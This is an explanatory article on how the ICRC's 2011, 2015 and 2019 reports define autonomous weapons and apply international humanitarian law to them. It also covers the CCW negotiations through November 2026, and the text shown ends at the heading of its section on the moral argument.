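# Autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence in the ICRC's "Challenges" reports of 2011, 2015 and 2019

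## The reports, the law they apply and the talks around them

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva that visits detainees, helps families separated by war find each other, and brings aid to the wounded and displaced. It also interprets and promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to a war may fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting, or no longer do. Since 2003 the ICRC has reported roughly every four years on the challenges that current wars pose for this law. It calls these documents "Challenges reports", after their title. The third, *International humanitarian law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2011), was the first to take up new technologies of warfare, including autonomous weapons. These are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without human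 intervention, though in 2011 the ICRC still used the term more narrowly.

### The standing of a Challenges report

The ICRC writes each report for the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which usually meets every four years. The Conference's *About the International Conference* lists its members: the ICRC, the national Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (currently 191), their International Federation, and the states party to the Geneva Conventions, the 1949 treaties at the core of IHL. Every state has ratified those Conventions, so nearly every government is entitled to a seat. The Red Cross and Red Crescent bodies have the same say as the states. UN agencies and non-governmental organisations attend as observers.

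The Conference adopts resolutions, by consensus where it can, and participants also make voluntary pledges. Nobody enforces either, but the organisers ask members to report on what they have done. Lawyers disagree about the legal weight of a resolution. One view, which the ICRC quotes in a discussion of the Conference, is that states' votes turn a private act into a "semiprivate legal act" on the edge of public international law.

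A Challenges report has less standing than a Conference resolution, because nobody votes on it. It is the ICRC's own text, meant to survey some current problems, prompt discussion and set out the organisation's positions. The covers of the 2015 and 2019 editions carry the words "For information". In 2015 the ICRC also sent the Conference two other reports on IHL, one on detention and one on compliance, for "consideration and appropriate action", and the Conference adopted resolutions on both subjects. A government can reject a passage in a Challenges report without breaching any obligation, though where the passage restates a treaty rule, the treaty still binds the states that joined it. Where the ICRC writes "in the ICRC's view", it is offering an interpretation that states may dispute.

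The 2015 Conference adopted ten resolutions but set no rules on autonomous weapons, and none of the resolution titles listed in the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's *Resolutions and reports* mentions them. The Challenges report was background reading for one of the meeting's five commissions. The Conference's second resolution in 2011 was a four-year action plan for implementing IHL. Its first five resolutions in 2019, according to its list of documents, concern national implementation of IHL, mental health, epidemics, family links and women in leadership.

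### The three editions

| | 2011 | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the series | Third, after 2003 and 2007 | Fourth | Fifth |
| Conference | 31st, 28 November to 1 December | 32nd, 8–10 December | 33rd, 9–12 December |
| Document number | 31IC/11/5.1.2 | 32IC/15/11 | 33IC/19/9.7 |
| Date | October 2011 | October 2015 | October 2019 |
| Status | Official working document | For information | For information |
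| Relevant pages | 36–40, on new technologies as a whole | 44–47, on autonomous weapons | 22–26, on autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence |
| Other new technologies covered | Cyber warfare, remote-controlled drones, automated weapons | Cyber warfare | Cyber warfare, weapons in outer space |

Each edition has only a few pages on autonomous weapons, and the sections around them help to explain them. Only the 2011 report has a separate section on remote-controlled drones, which the ICRC treated as legally simpler than autonomous weapons. A person activates, directs and fires the weapon, however far away, so the duty to obey the law clearly rests with that person and the party he or she fights for. The ICRC's doubts about drones were practical, because an operator flooded with contradictory data, or watching several aircraft at once, may be unable to apply the rules properly. The 2011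 pages on autonomous weapons begin with the question of who is responsible when no operator makes the decision.

All three reports discuss cyber warfare. In 2011 the ICRC worried that a virus released into a military network could spread to civilian systems, which would make it an indiscriminate weapon. By 2019 the ICRC could examine real attacks and found many of them fairly discriminate from a technical point of view, although it thought IHL would have prohibited a number of them in an armed conflict. The 2019 section on outer space deals with satellites that serve both soldiers and civilians. Disabling one could cut off navigation, weather forecasts or disaster relief on the ground.

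The ICRC makes the same two points about each of these technologies. First, existing law covers a new weapon from the start, whether or not a treaty names it. Second, that law may still leave gaps, which states are free to fill. In its 2011 report, the ICRC wrote that new technologies "do not change existing law, but rather must abide by it", while current norms "might need to be elaborated". The later dispute over autonomous weapons is largely about the second point.

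### The rules

Suppose an air force plans to bomb a fuel depot at the edge of a town.

*Distinction* allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. A depot that supplies enemy tanks is a military objective because it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite advantage, but the bakery across the road is not. Attackers also may not target a wounded soldier who can no longer fight.

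*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule allows breaking windows to destroy a depot that supplies an offensive, but not killing a hundred residents to destroy a few barrels of diesel. Between those extremes somebody has to judge, because the rule gives no formula for weighing lives against military gain.

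*Precautions in attack* are the steps an attacker must take to apply the first two rules. The planners must do what is feasible to verify that the depot still serves the army, and choose the bomb, angle and time that spare the most civilians. If refugees stop at the gate as the aircraft approaches, and the expected harm becomes excessive, the crew must break off the attack.

The ICRC classes the core of these rules as customary law in both wars between states and civil wars, so they also bind countries that did not sign Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that spells them out. Whether a commander complied depends on what they knew at the time, including the weapon's foreseeable effects. A bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation.

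*Legal review* comes much earlier, before the bomb reaches the air force. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to determine whether a new weapon that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of a new missile, for example, would ask whether its guidance is accurate enough to direct it at one building. Sweden and the United States set up such reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol was adopted. The ICRC believes that the duty also follows from the Geneva Conventions themselves and therefore applies to every state. Australia, the Netherlands and Switzerland have taken a similar view, but this is an interpretation, as the Conventions do not explicitly require reviews. States carry out the reviews themselves, and in 2019 the ICRC was still urging them to share their methods and, as far as feasible,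 their results.

Under the *Martens Clause*, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. A government could not argue that a weapon nobody had imagined in 1977 was lawful just because no treaty mentioned it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the clause's applicability "is not to be doubted" and called it an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology. It is harder to say how much the clause forbids on its own, which matters for autonomous weapons because the ethical case against them relies on the clause.

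### The talks, 2014 to 2026

The ICRC followed its 2011 report with an expert meeting in Geneva on 26–28 March 2014. According to the meeting's report (ICRC, 2014), 21 states took part, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom, along with 13 independent experts. Only the American and British governments had by then published policies on autonomous weapons. The United States required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the United Kingdom promised that weapons would always operate under human control. One speaker said that a developer could already build a weapon that selected and attacked targets fully autonomously, if the user accepted a high rate of failures and accidents.

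Some participants thought existing IHL was sufficient, while others wanted an explicit ban or a new rule that would require and define "meaningful human control". Twelve years later, governments still disagreed in much the same way.

States opened their own discussions in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiaries. After two years of expert meetings, the ICRC reported broad agreement that people must keep "meaningful, appropriate or effective" control over the selection and attack of targets. As the three adjectives show, states did not settle how strong that control must be. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over the work in 2017. In its third paper on the subject, the ICRC cited the group's 2018 report and noted that states now spoke of human control or "human responsibility",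 and that opinion varied on what this meant in practice.

In November 2019, a month after the date on that paper, the CCW states endorsed eleven guiding principles drawn up by the group. These affirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles are not legally binding and contain no prohibitions. In 2023 the states asked the group to formulate elements of a possible instrument, but did not decide what kind of instrument it would be.

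The group finished in the first days of September 2026, under a Dutch chair. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported the Dutch government's view that the agreed document was a breakthrough. Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks for the newsletter Spoiler Alert, thought it was heavily watered down.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do next. A proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 had majority support, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published mid-conference. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, put the number at around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The CCW works by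 consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Delegates were also debating a sentence under which the text would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary", which is close to the position of those who in 2014 thought existing law was enough. Around two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later both were gone, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over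 the next two years.

Participants described this result very differently. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that it was a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. He told AFP, in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), that he expected the process to establish which weapons IHL already forbids and which it leaves open to regulation. In a statement reported in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting. In Løvold's view, the conference had failed to launch negotiations.

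The text supports both descriptions. Work on "an instrument" goes further than work on "elements" of one, but the mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and the states that struck out "negotiate" can still veto any decision on that. A binding protocol by 2028 remains possible, but Russia and the United States would have to accept what they refused in November. Farge reported that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside the CCW. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent. Willing governments negotiated it outside the CCW after the CCW had produced only restrictions, though the United States, Russia and Israel never joined it.

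By the time of the conference, the ICRC had moved well beyond its 2019 call for internationally agreed limits. In August the ICRC (2026) had published a working paper on what a legally binding instrument should contain. When the talks ended, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding rules. On 24 November its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the matter to the UN Security Council. She argued in *ICRC president* (2026) that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

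## What counts as an autonomous weapon

As of March 2026, international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (US Congressional Research Service, 2026). The ICRC has offered its own definition, and the set of weapons it covers changed a great deal between 2011 and 2015.

### 2011: machines that learn

The ICRC (2011) sorted weapons into three classes under the heading "New technologies of warfare". Remote-controlled weapons, such as armed drones, have a human operator. It defined an automated weapon as one that can "function in a self-contained and independent manner" once deployed. Its examples were automated sentry guns, certain anti-vehicle mines and sensor-fused munitions, which use sensors to detect a type of object, such as a tank, and then attack it. A sentry gun might ask an intruder for a password and fire or hold fire depending on the spoken reply.

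The ICRC described an autonomous weapon as one that "can learn or adapt its functioning in response to changing circumstances". It added that a "truly autonomous" system would need artificial intelligence able to apply international humanitarian law, and that such systems had "not yet been weaponized".

These sentences contain two tests. The first is whether a weapon can learn in the field, and the second is whether it can apply the law. A weapon that learned but could not tell a soldier from a civilian would pass only the first. If the second test is part of the definition, a weapon that cannot apply the law cannot be truly autonomous. The second test makes more sense as a requirement that the ICRC thought such a weapon would have to meet, since the next paragraph doubts that anyone could ever program a weapon to meet it. On either reading, no truly autonomous weapon existed in 2011.

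The line between automated and autonomous weapons was also hard to draw. A missile-defence system that recalculates its aim as the incoming missile turns could be described as adapting its functioning or as only running its program. The ICRC did not say how much adaptation was enough to make a weapon autonomous. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records an expert meeting where all three speakers on definitions agreed that no clear line separates the two. One of them saw no technical difference, because both kinds of system run without human intervention once somebody has switched them on.

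### 2015: selecting and attacking

By 2015 the ICRC had dropped that distinction. In that year's report, it observed that the various proposed definitions shared the idea of a weapon that can independently select and attack targets, and it based its own definition on this. It used "autonomous weapon systems" as an "umbrella term" for any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Attacking includes using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. A person still activates the weapon, but its sensors and programming then carry out steps that people ordinarily control directly.

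The definition no longer includes learning or artificial intelligence. As the ICRC explained in 2016, the test depends on what the human does, not on a "degree of autonomy". A weapon can therefore meet the definition whether its maker calls it "highly automated" or "fully autonomous".

The weapons the ICRC called automated in 2011 already fitted this description. It wrote that they "independently verify or detect a particular type of target object" before they fire or detonate. In 2015 it said that weapons with autonomy in their critical functions already included sentry guns, air and missile defences, "active protection" systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle, armed underwater vehicles, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit.

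Many of these weapons have an autonomous mode that the crew can switch on for a fixed period, so the same launcher may be autonomous only some of the time. Weapons supervised by humans still count as autonomous. The ICRC applied the term to existing systems even though it believed that operators oversaw most of them in real time.

The 2011 and 2015 reports use the phrase "paradigm shift" with different meanings. In 2011 the ICRC expected the deployment of autonomous weapons to mark such a shift. In 2015 it wrote that the shift was "not a sudden development" but the result of autonomy increasing gradually for years.

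### 2019: what the user does not know

The ICRC (2019) kept the definition and added an account of how an attack begins. The weapon itself sets off the attack when it detects something in its surroundings that matches a "generalized target profile". The profile describes a type of target, for example by the shape, speed, or infrared or radar signature of a certain military vehicle, rather than an individual vehicle. So, "to varying degrees", the user does not know which target the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

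Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition that homes in on the emissions of air-defence radars. The commander has chosen the kind of target and the area and duration of the search. The munition will hit whichever matching radar comes on first, and the commander may learn which one only afterwards. A soldier who buries a mine knows to the metre where it will explode, but not who will set it off or in what year. Someone who fires an ordinary missile at a particular bridge has settled the target, place and time by the moment of launch.

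This account explains better than the 2015 text why very simple devices belong in the category. The ICRC drew that conclusion explicitly in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025 that it reissued with updates in 2026. The paper lists heat, movement and weight among the signals that can trigger an attack, and mines and sensor-fused munitions among the existing weapons that qualify. It describes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Under its definition, a weapon is not autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target somebody has already chosen.

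The table applies each of the four texts to the same weapons. "Inferred" means that the weapon does not appear in the ICRC's definition or examples in that text, so the answer is based only on the text's wording.

| | 2011 | 2015 | 2019 | 2026 position paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | Remote-controlled | Not autonomous | Not autonomous (inferred) | Not autonomous (inferred) |
| Sentry gun | Automated | Autonomous | Autonomous if it fires by itself (inferred) | Autonomous if it fires by itself (inferred) |
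| Sensor-fused munition | Automated | Autonomous (inferred) | Autonomous (inferred) | Autonomous |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Automated, for "certain" types | Probably autonomous (inferred) | Autonomous (inferred) | Autonomous |
| Missile defence in automatic mode | Automated (inferred) | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Loitering munition that finds its own target | Automated (inferred) | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
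| System that learns after launch | Autonomous | Autonomous if it selects and attacks targets itself (inferred) | Same as 2015 (inferred) | Same as 2015, with learning as an added risk |

The inference about the mine under the 2015 report is the least certain of these, because that report refers to a weapon using its "sensors, programming and weapon(s)", and a mine with a simple pressure plate has no programming.

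It is uncertain whether sentry guns count as autonomous weapons, because it is disputed whether they can fire without an operator. At the 2016 meeting, a speaker said that the Sentry Tech gun detects and identifies people by itself but that its operators fire it only by remote control. Another participant said the same of the South Korean models that the ICRC had cited in its background paper. If they were right, those guns were remote-controlled weapons, and the ICRC had been too quick to include them in its 2015 list. The 2019 list leaves out sentry guns, though the ICRC gave no reason.

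### What the new definition changed

Under the 2011 definition, a government could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons and that the subject could wait. The 2015 definition included some weapons that many armed forces had owned for years, so the ICRC could ask them how they used these weapons and what limits they set. One answer came from a speaker at the 2016 meeting, who described C-RAM, a system that protects military bases by shooting down rockets and mortar rounds. The computer receives the flight paths of civilian aircraft and works out zones in which it may fire. The commander decides when to switch the system on and can switch it off at any time. Rounds that miss destroy themselves. The speaker knew of no reported harm to civilians in eleven years. A study limited to future robots would have had no such record to examine, though this record is narrow because C-RAM shoots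 at incoming projectiles, not at people.

The change also gave learning a different role. In 2011 the ICRC defined an autonomous weapon by its ability to learn. Since then it has treated learning as a feature that can make an autonomous weapon more dangerous, because a system that changes its behaviour after activation may do things its user could not foresee. In the 2026 paper the ICRC gives this as a reason why some autonomous weapons are probably unlawful in themselves.

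Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the 2011 text can depend on when it learns. As a participant pointed out in 2016, a machine can learn before an operation or during it. Engineers might train a drone's image-recognition software on thousands of pictures of tanks and then freeze it before launch. The drone would learn nothing in flight, so on a strict reading of the 2011 text it would be automated rather than autonomous, however sophisticated its software. Under the later definitions, it would be autonomous if it selected and attacked a tank by itself. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence has described as an autonomous loitering munition, may be such a weapon. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, it can reportedly use artificial intelligence to find, select and attack targets without an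 operator.

The focus on critical functions also has a drawback, because it directs attention to how a weapon attacks even when the immediate danger is how it moves. A speaker in 2016 imagined a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack but complete freedom in how it reaches its target. It could do a good deal of damage by driving through a village on the way.

### The American and British definitions

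The US Defense Department adopted Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, three years before the ICRC's second definition, and its wording is close to the ICRC's. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. It recognises a subtype, the operator-supervised weapon, whose operator can stop it.

The main difference is the department's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. One of the department's examples of a group is "a particular formation of enemy tanks". A sensor-fused munition fired at such a formation would arguably be semi-autonomous under the department's definition, because a person chose the formation, but it is autonomous under the ICRC's because nobody chose the individual tank.

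Just Security describes a swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the tanks still count as a "group" that the swarm may hunt for one by one. The case is easier to classify under the ICRC's definition, because the swarm would have chosen among the tanks even if they had stayed together.

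Classification can also depend on how soldiers use a weapon. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator only supervising. In practice, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each attack, so the drone works as a semi-autonomous weapon. The facts may also be disputed. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking retreating fighters and supply convoys without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer, STM, rejects.

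The edition of the directive quoted here, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has been in force since 25 January 2023 but may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a broader definition that would treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. The ICRC's 2026 paper takes a narrower view and excludes software that only advises the people who choose targets.

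Britain once used a much narrower definition. In a 2017 doctrine publication on unmanned aircraft, its Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". An officer might tell such a machine to keep enemy armour away from a bridge and leave it to work out how. A loitering munition that chooses which radar to attack can't do this, so it would count as automated. The definition resembles the ICRC's idea of 2011 and is politically convenient in the same way, because a government can use it to renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owns. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee found that the government had no operational definition of autonomous weapons and urged it to adopt one.

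### Is the ICRC's definition too broad?

Some participants at the 2016 meeting thought a definition that includes missile defences, which states regard as lawful, was a poor basis for regulation. One said that governments would need a narrower definition before they could agree on rules. A navy that has relied for decades on automatic guns to stop incoming missiles would be reluctant to sign a treaty against "autonomous weapons" if it covered those guns.

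The ICRC replied that it was not using the definition to develop new law or establish a prohibition. It wanted to look at every weapon that raises the same basic questions, including weapons that may turn out to be unproblematic. Another participant agreed, because comparison with existing weapons could show which features make a weapon problematic.

That reply is out of date, because the ICRC now wants a treaty and proposes nearly the same definition for it. It says the bans would apply only to two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target human beings. The bans would therefore not cover a ship's missile defence.

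This answers the objection to a ban but only part of the objection to regulation, because the ICRC also wants to restrict "all other" autonomous weapons. It would limit their targets, how long and over what area they operate, and the situations in which armed forces may use them, and it would require effective human supervision. This would change little for many accepted weapons, since the ICRC says that armed forces already use most of them where no civilians are present and that operators supervise almost all of them. But one of the proposed limits would confine these weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. A system that intercepts rockets above a town may not comply, so its owners would want an exception in the text.

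Mines already have their own treaties, so a state could reasonably ask why a new one should mention them. The ICRC includes them partly because of their history. Armies used mines with far fewer constraints than other self-triggering weapons, and the harm to civilians led states to negotiate those treaties.

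## Whether autonomous weapons can be used lawfully, and who must decide

The ICRC did not argue in any of the three Challenges reports that all autonomous weapons are unlawful. In 2011 and 2015 it mainly doubted that a machine could make the judgements the law requires. By 2019 it mainly argued that people must make those judgements, however capable the machine is. Better engineering might resolve the earlier doubt, but it cannot change the fact that the law binds people.

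### Can a machine make the judgements?

In 2011 the ICRC described developing a weapon able to apply IHL as "a monumental programming challenge that may well prove impossible". Such a weapon would have to tell a civilian from a combatant, a fighter from a wounded soldier, and a combatant from a hunter. A hunter also carries a rifle and creeps through the woods, so the two might look much the same on camera.

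In 2015 the ICRC specified that the weapon itself would have to apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. It doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with the law outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments, "at least for the foreseeable future". A ship's gun that shoots down missiles on the open sea could be one of these narrow cases, unlike a weapon that searches for gunmen in a town.

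The words "foreseeable future" tie this argument to the technology of 2015. Software has since become far better at interpreting images and context, so anyone who uses the argument in 2026 has to show that it still holds for current systems. The ICRC's remark that these judgements are "inherently qualitative" depends less on the technology of the time. A computer may be able to estimate how many people are in a building, but the law sets no number of civilian deaths that destroying a radar would justify.

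In its position paper on autonomous weapons and IHL, first published in October 2025, the ICRC gives examples in which sensors may not be enough to apply the law. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy may be attacked during the theft. States also disagree about what a white flag means, with Belgium and France reading it as surrender and Canada and the United States reading it as an offer to talk. But soldiers also struggle with such cases, so the examples don't show that a machine would do worse.

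In 2011, the ICRC conceded that a robot might in theory behave more ethically and cautiously than a soldier, because it has no emotions or self-interest and does not lose comrades. It saw no evidence yet that anyone could build such a robot. It did not repeat the concession in its 2015 or 2019 pages on autonomous weapons.

Marco Sassòli, a Geneva law professor who once worked for the ICRC, developed this idea in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014). He argued that a soldier who waits to see whether an approaching man is armed may be killed, but a machine has no survival instinct and can hold its fire. Machines also do not hate, and only people can deliberately break a rule they know. His argument held only if the machine could follow the rules. He thought proportionality would be particularly difficult, because the advantage of a strike changes with the commander's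 plans and the machine would need constant updates.

In a position paper, the ICRC (2021) replied that comparing humans with machines is a mistake, because people fight the war in either case. It said the right comparison is between people who attack targets they have chosen and people who use weapons that strike targets they have not specifically chosen. It claimed that the second method makes every existing difficulty worse.

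The ICRC is right about what to compare, but its conclusion is too broad. A pilot under fire may pick a target in seconds and get it wrong, while a munition that can circle for an hour and turn away when a bus appears might kill fewer civilians. Which method is safer depends on the weapon, the place and the alternative.

### The duty to judge

The ICRC wrote in 2019 that "it is humans, not machines, that comply with and implement these rules". The treaty text supports this, since Additional Protocol I addresses several of its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a munition does not plan or decide. On this view, the useful question is whether a weapon's user can comply with the law while using it, not whether the weapon itself complies.

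The ICRC also said that people must make their assessments "reasonably proximate in time to the attack", and that any assumptions they made while planning must remain valid until the attack is carried out. It did not set a limit in minutes or hours for either condition.

Much then depends on when an attack begins. In the 2025 paper the ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this, but argues that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon. It cites the CCW's rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment somebody lays the mine. On this reading the first condition is easy to meet, because the commander judges just before activation, but the second becomes very demanding. The commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

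The ICRC accepts that machines can perform technical tasks, provided that people judge whether they perform them well enough for the attack at hand. A commander with a predictable, well-tested weapon can foresee more and so may lawfully use it in more situations. But for the ICRC, general confidence in the weapon is not enough, because the commander has to judge the particular attack. A supporter of autonomous weapons could accept the earlier points but argue that a commander does their duty by choosing a reliable machine.

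### An invented case: the radar and the clinic

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to spend two hours searching a district for the signature of an enemy air-defence radar. At launch, no radar is known to be near civilians. Fifty minutes later, the enemy tows one into a yard beside a clinic and switches it on. The munition detects the matching signature and dives at the radar.

The munition has recognised its target correctly, since the radar is still a military objective beside the clinic. But its sensor detects only radar emissions, so it cannot take the patients into account. Engineers could add a camera and a map and block any strike within 300 metres of a medical building. The munition still wouldn't weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but it would follow a rule stricter than the law, and the patients would survive. Better engineering would answer much of the capacity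 argument in this case, but not if the clinic had opened last week in a school and was missing from the map. The enemy might also learn to protect its radars by parking them beside clinics.

The duty argument depends on what the commander could foresee. Mobile radars move, so if the clinic was on the map, the commander could have foreseen a strike beside it. The commander could have excluded the streets around it, cut the search to fifteen minutes, or kept a link to someone who could call off the munition. If another available weapon would have let a person see the clinic before firing, the rule on precautions may have required the commander to use that weapon instead. If nobody could reasonably have known about the clinic, the commander may have complied with the law even though patients died.

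Whether the expected harm was excessive depends on the military advantage of the strike as well as on what was known about the clinic. According to the 2025 paper, a commander who sends munitions against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system may judge each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack. If the strikes are unrelated, the commander has to justify each one separately. Harm that would be excessive for one isolated radar might not be if the radar was protecting an entire front.

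In the ICRC's view, a technical safeguard, such as a filter that recognises clinics, does not by itself satisfy the commander's duty to take precautions. Such a filter can give the commander good reason to expect a strike to be lawful, if the commander knows how it performs in the district and weather where it will be used.

### Legal review and predictability

A legal review takes place long before a commander knows where the weapon will be used. In 2015 the ICRC wrote that reviewers must fully understand a weapon's capabilities and foresee its effects, notably through testing. This is harder the more a weapon determines its own actions in complex surroundings, and no standard methods existed at the time for testing such weapons. If a weapon remained unpredictable, the reviewer might have to reject it or require human control that would limit or even eliminate its autonomy.

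By 2019 the ICRC held that reviewers must be satisfied that the weapon's design and method of use would not prevent a commander from exercising the judgement that IHL requires. If they are not satisfied, they must refuse the weapon or limit its use. Reviewers of the invented munition might test whether it confuses military radars with those of airports and ships, and whether jamming cuts the link to its operator. They might then approve it only for short searches away from towns.

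Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, makes such tests less informative. The ICRC warned that nobody can fully simulate in advance how an unpredictable system will interact with a changing environment. The commander may also be unable to find out how the software turns an input into an output. The ICRC therefore suggested that states start reviews earlier in development, repeat them more often and set new standards for testing.

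A weapon that goes on learning after approval may no longer behave like the weapon the reviewers tested. The 2025 paper calls for a new review whenever learning changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets. Reviewers can do this if engineers update the software between missions, but not if the change happens in flight. The ICRC thinks a careful review under existing law should already lead to many of the limits it wants in a treaty. It still wants the treaty, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires.

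### Who answers for an unlawful strike

In 2011 the ICRC asked who would be responsible if the use of an autonomous weapon led to a war crime: the programmer, the manufacturer or the command that deployed it. It also asked whether anyone could lawfully or ethically deploy the weapon if responsibility could not be determined.

In 2015, the ICRC noted that some feared an "accountability gap", while others thought someone would always be responsible, because a person decides to deploy the weapon. The ICRC saw a real difficulty in criminal law. A programmer may not know where the weapon will be used, and a commander may not know what it will attack, so both may lack the knowledge or intent required for a conviction.

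A programmer who deliberately programs a weapon to commit war crimes is criminally liable, and so is a commander who sends an anti-personnel weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into a populated area. Commanders who knowingly use a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict may also be liable for serious violations, to the extent that the decision was reckless.

Suppose the strike beside the clinic was unlawful. The commander did not mean to hit patients, so the case would probably depend on whether launching a two-hour search near a known clinic was reckless. Even recklessness might not be enough for a conviction, because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

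The state is easier to hold responsible, at least in theory, because it is liable for violations by its armed forces. The ICRC wrote that a state could also be liable for violations caused by a weapon it had not properly tested or reviewed. Manufacturers and programmers could face product-liability claims for malfunctions or programming errors. Such claims might bring the patients' families compensation, but the families would have to find a court willing to hear a case about a foreign weapon used in war.

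The ICRC's wording has changed. In 2015 it said intent might be lacking because of "the fact that the machine takes the targeting decisions". In the 2025 paper it says that some proponents of autonomous weapons speak of machines making a "decision", and it insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The newer wording makes it harder for a commander to blame the machine, but intent could still be lacking. The 2025 paper leaves accountability outside its scope.

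### Human control or human judgment

The 2015 report's discussion of autonomous weapons ends under a heading that calls for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The ICRC did not define the phrase. The kind and degree of control would depend on the weapon, its task, its surroundings and its targets.

In 2019 the ICRC divided control into three stages, which the invented munition can illustrate:

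- *Development:* engineers decide which radar signatures it recognises and how long it can fly, and they test whether it obeys a recall signal.
- *Activation:* the commander chooses the district and the two hours, knowing what else is there.
- *Operation:* an operator watches the search and can call the munition off.

The ICRC considers activation and operation the most important stages for complying with the law. Control at the design stage is not enough on its own, because an engineer working years earlier cannot know about a clinic near the target. Design still matters at the later stages, because an operator cannot recall a munition built without a radio link.

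The ICRC's one firm conclusion about the limits of autonomy in its 2019 report is that a weapon that is "unsupervised, unpredictable and unconstrained in time and space" would be unlawful. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. Weapons with only one of these faults, such as a predictable munition that searches a small area without supervision, are harder to judge. For these, the ICRC listed questions that existing law does not fully answer, including how much supervision and predictability a weapon needs.

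The United States prefers the term "human judgment" to "human control". In a 2018 working paper for the CCW group, it argued that "control" can mislead. An operator who approves every strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. A commander may also judge a situation carefully and then launch a weapon that needs no further attention. The Pentagon's directive does, however, require autonomous weapons to operate within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or seek further input from an operator.

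The American objection is a good argument against requiring somebody to press a button for each strike, but the ICRC did not ask for that in 2019. It wanted commanders to have enough control to make "context-specific judgments", so it treated control as a means to judgment. The two positions still differ over the clinic, because careful judgment at launch might satisfy the American standard, while the ICRC also wants somebody to be able to intervene when the radar moves.

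Diplomats have tried to combine the terms "judgement" and "control". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a background paper from the group's chair on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". But WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported in 2026 that some delegations still opposed concepts related to human control.

### The moral argument

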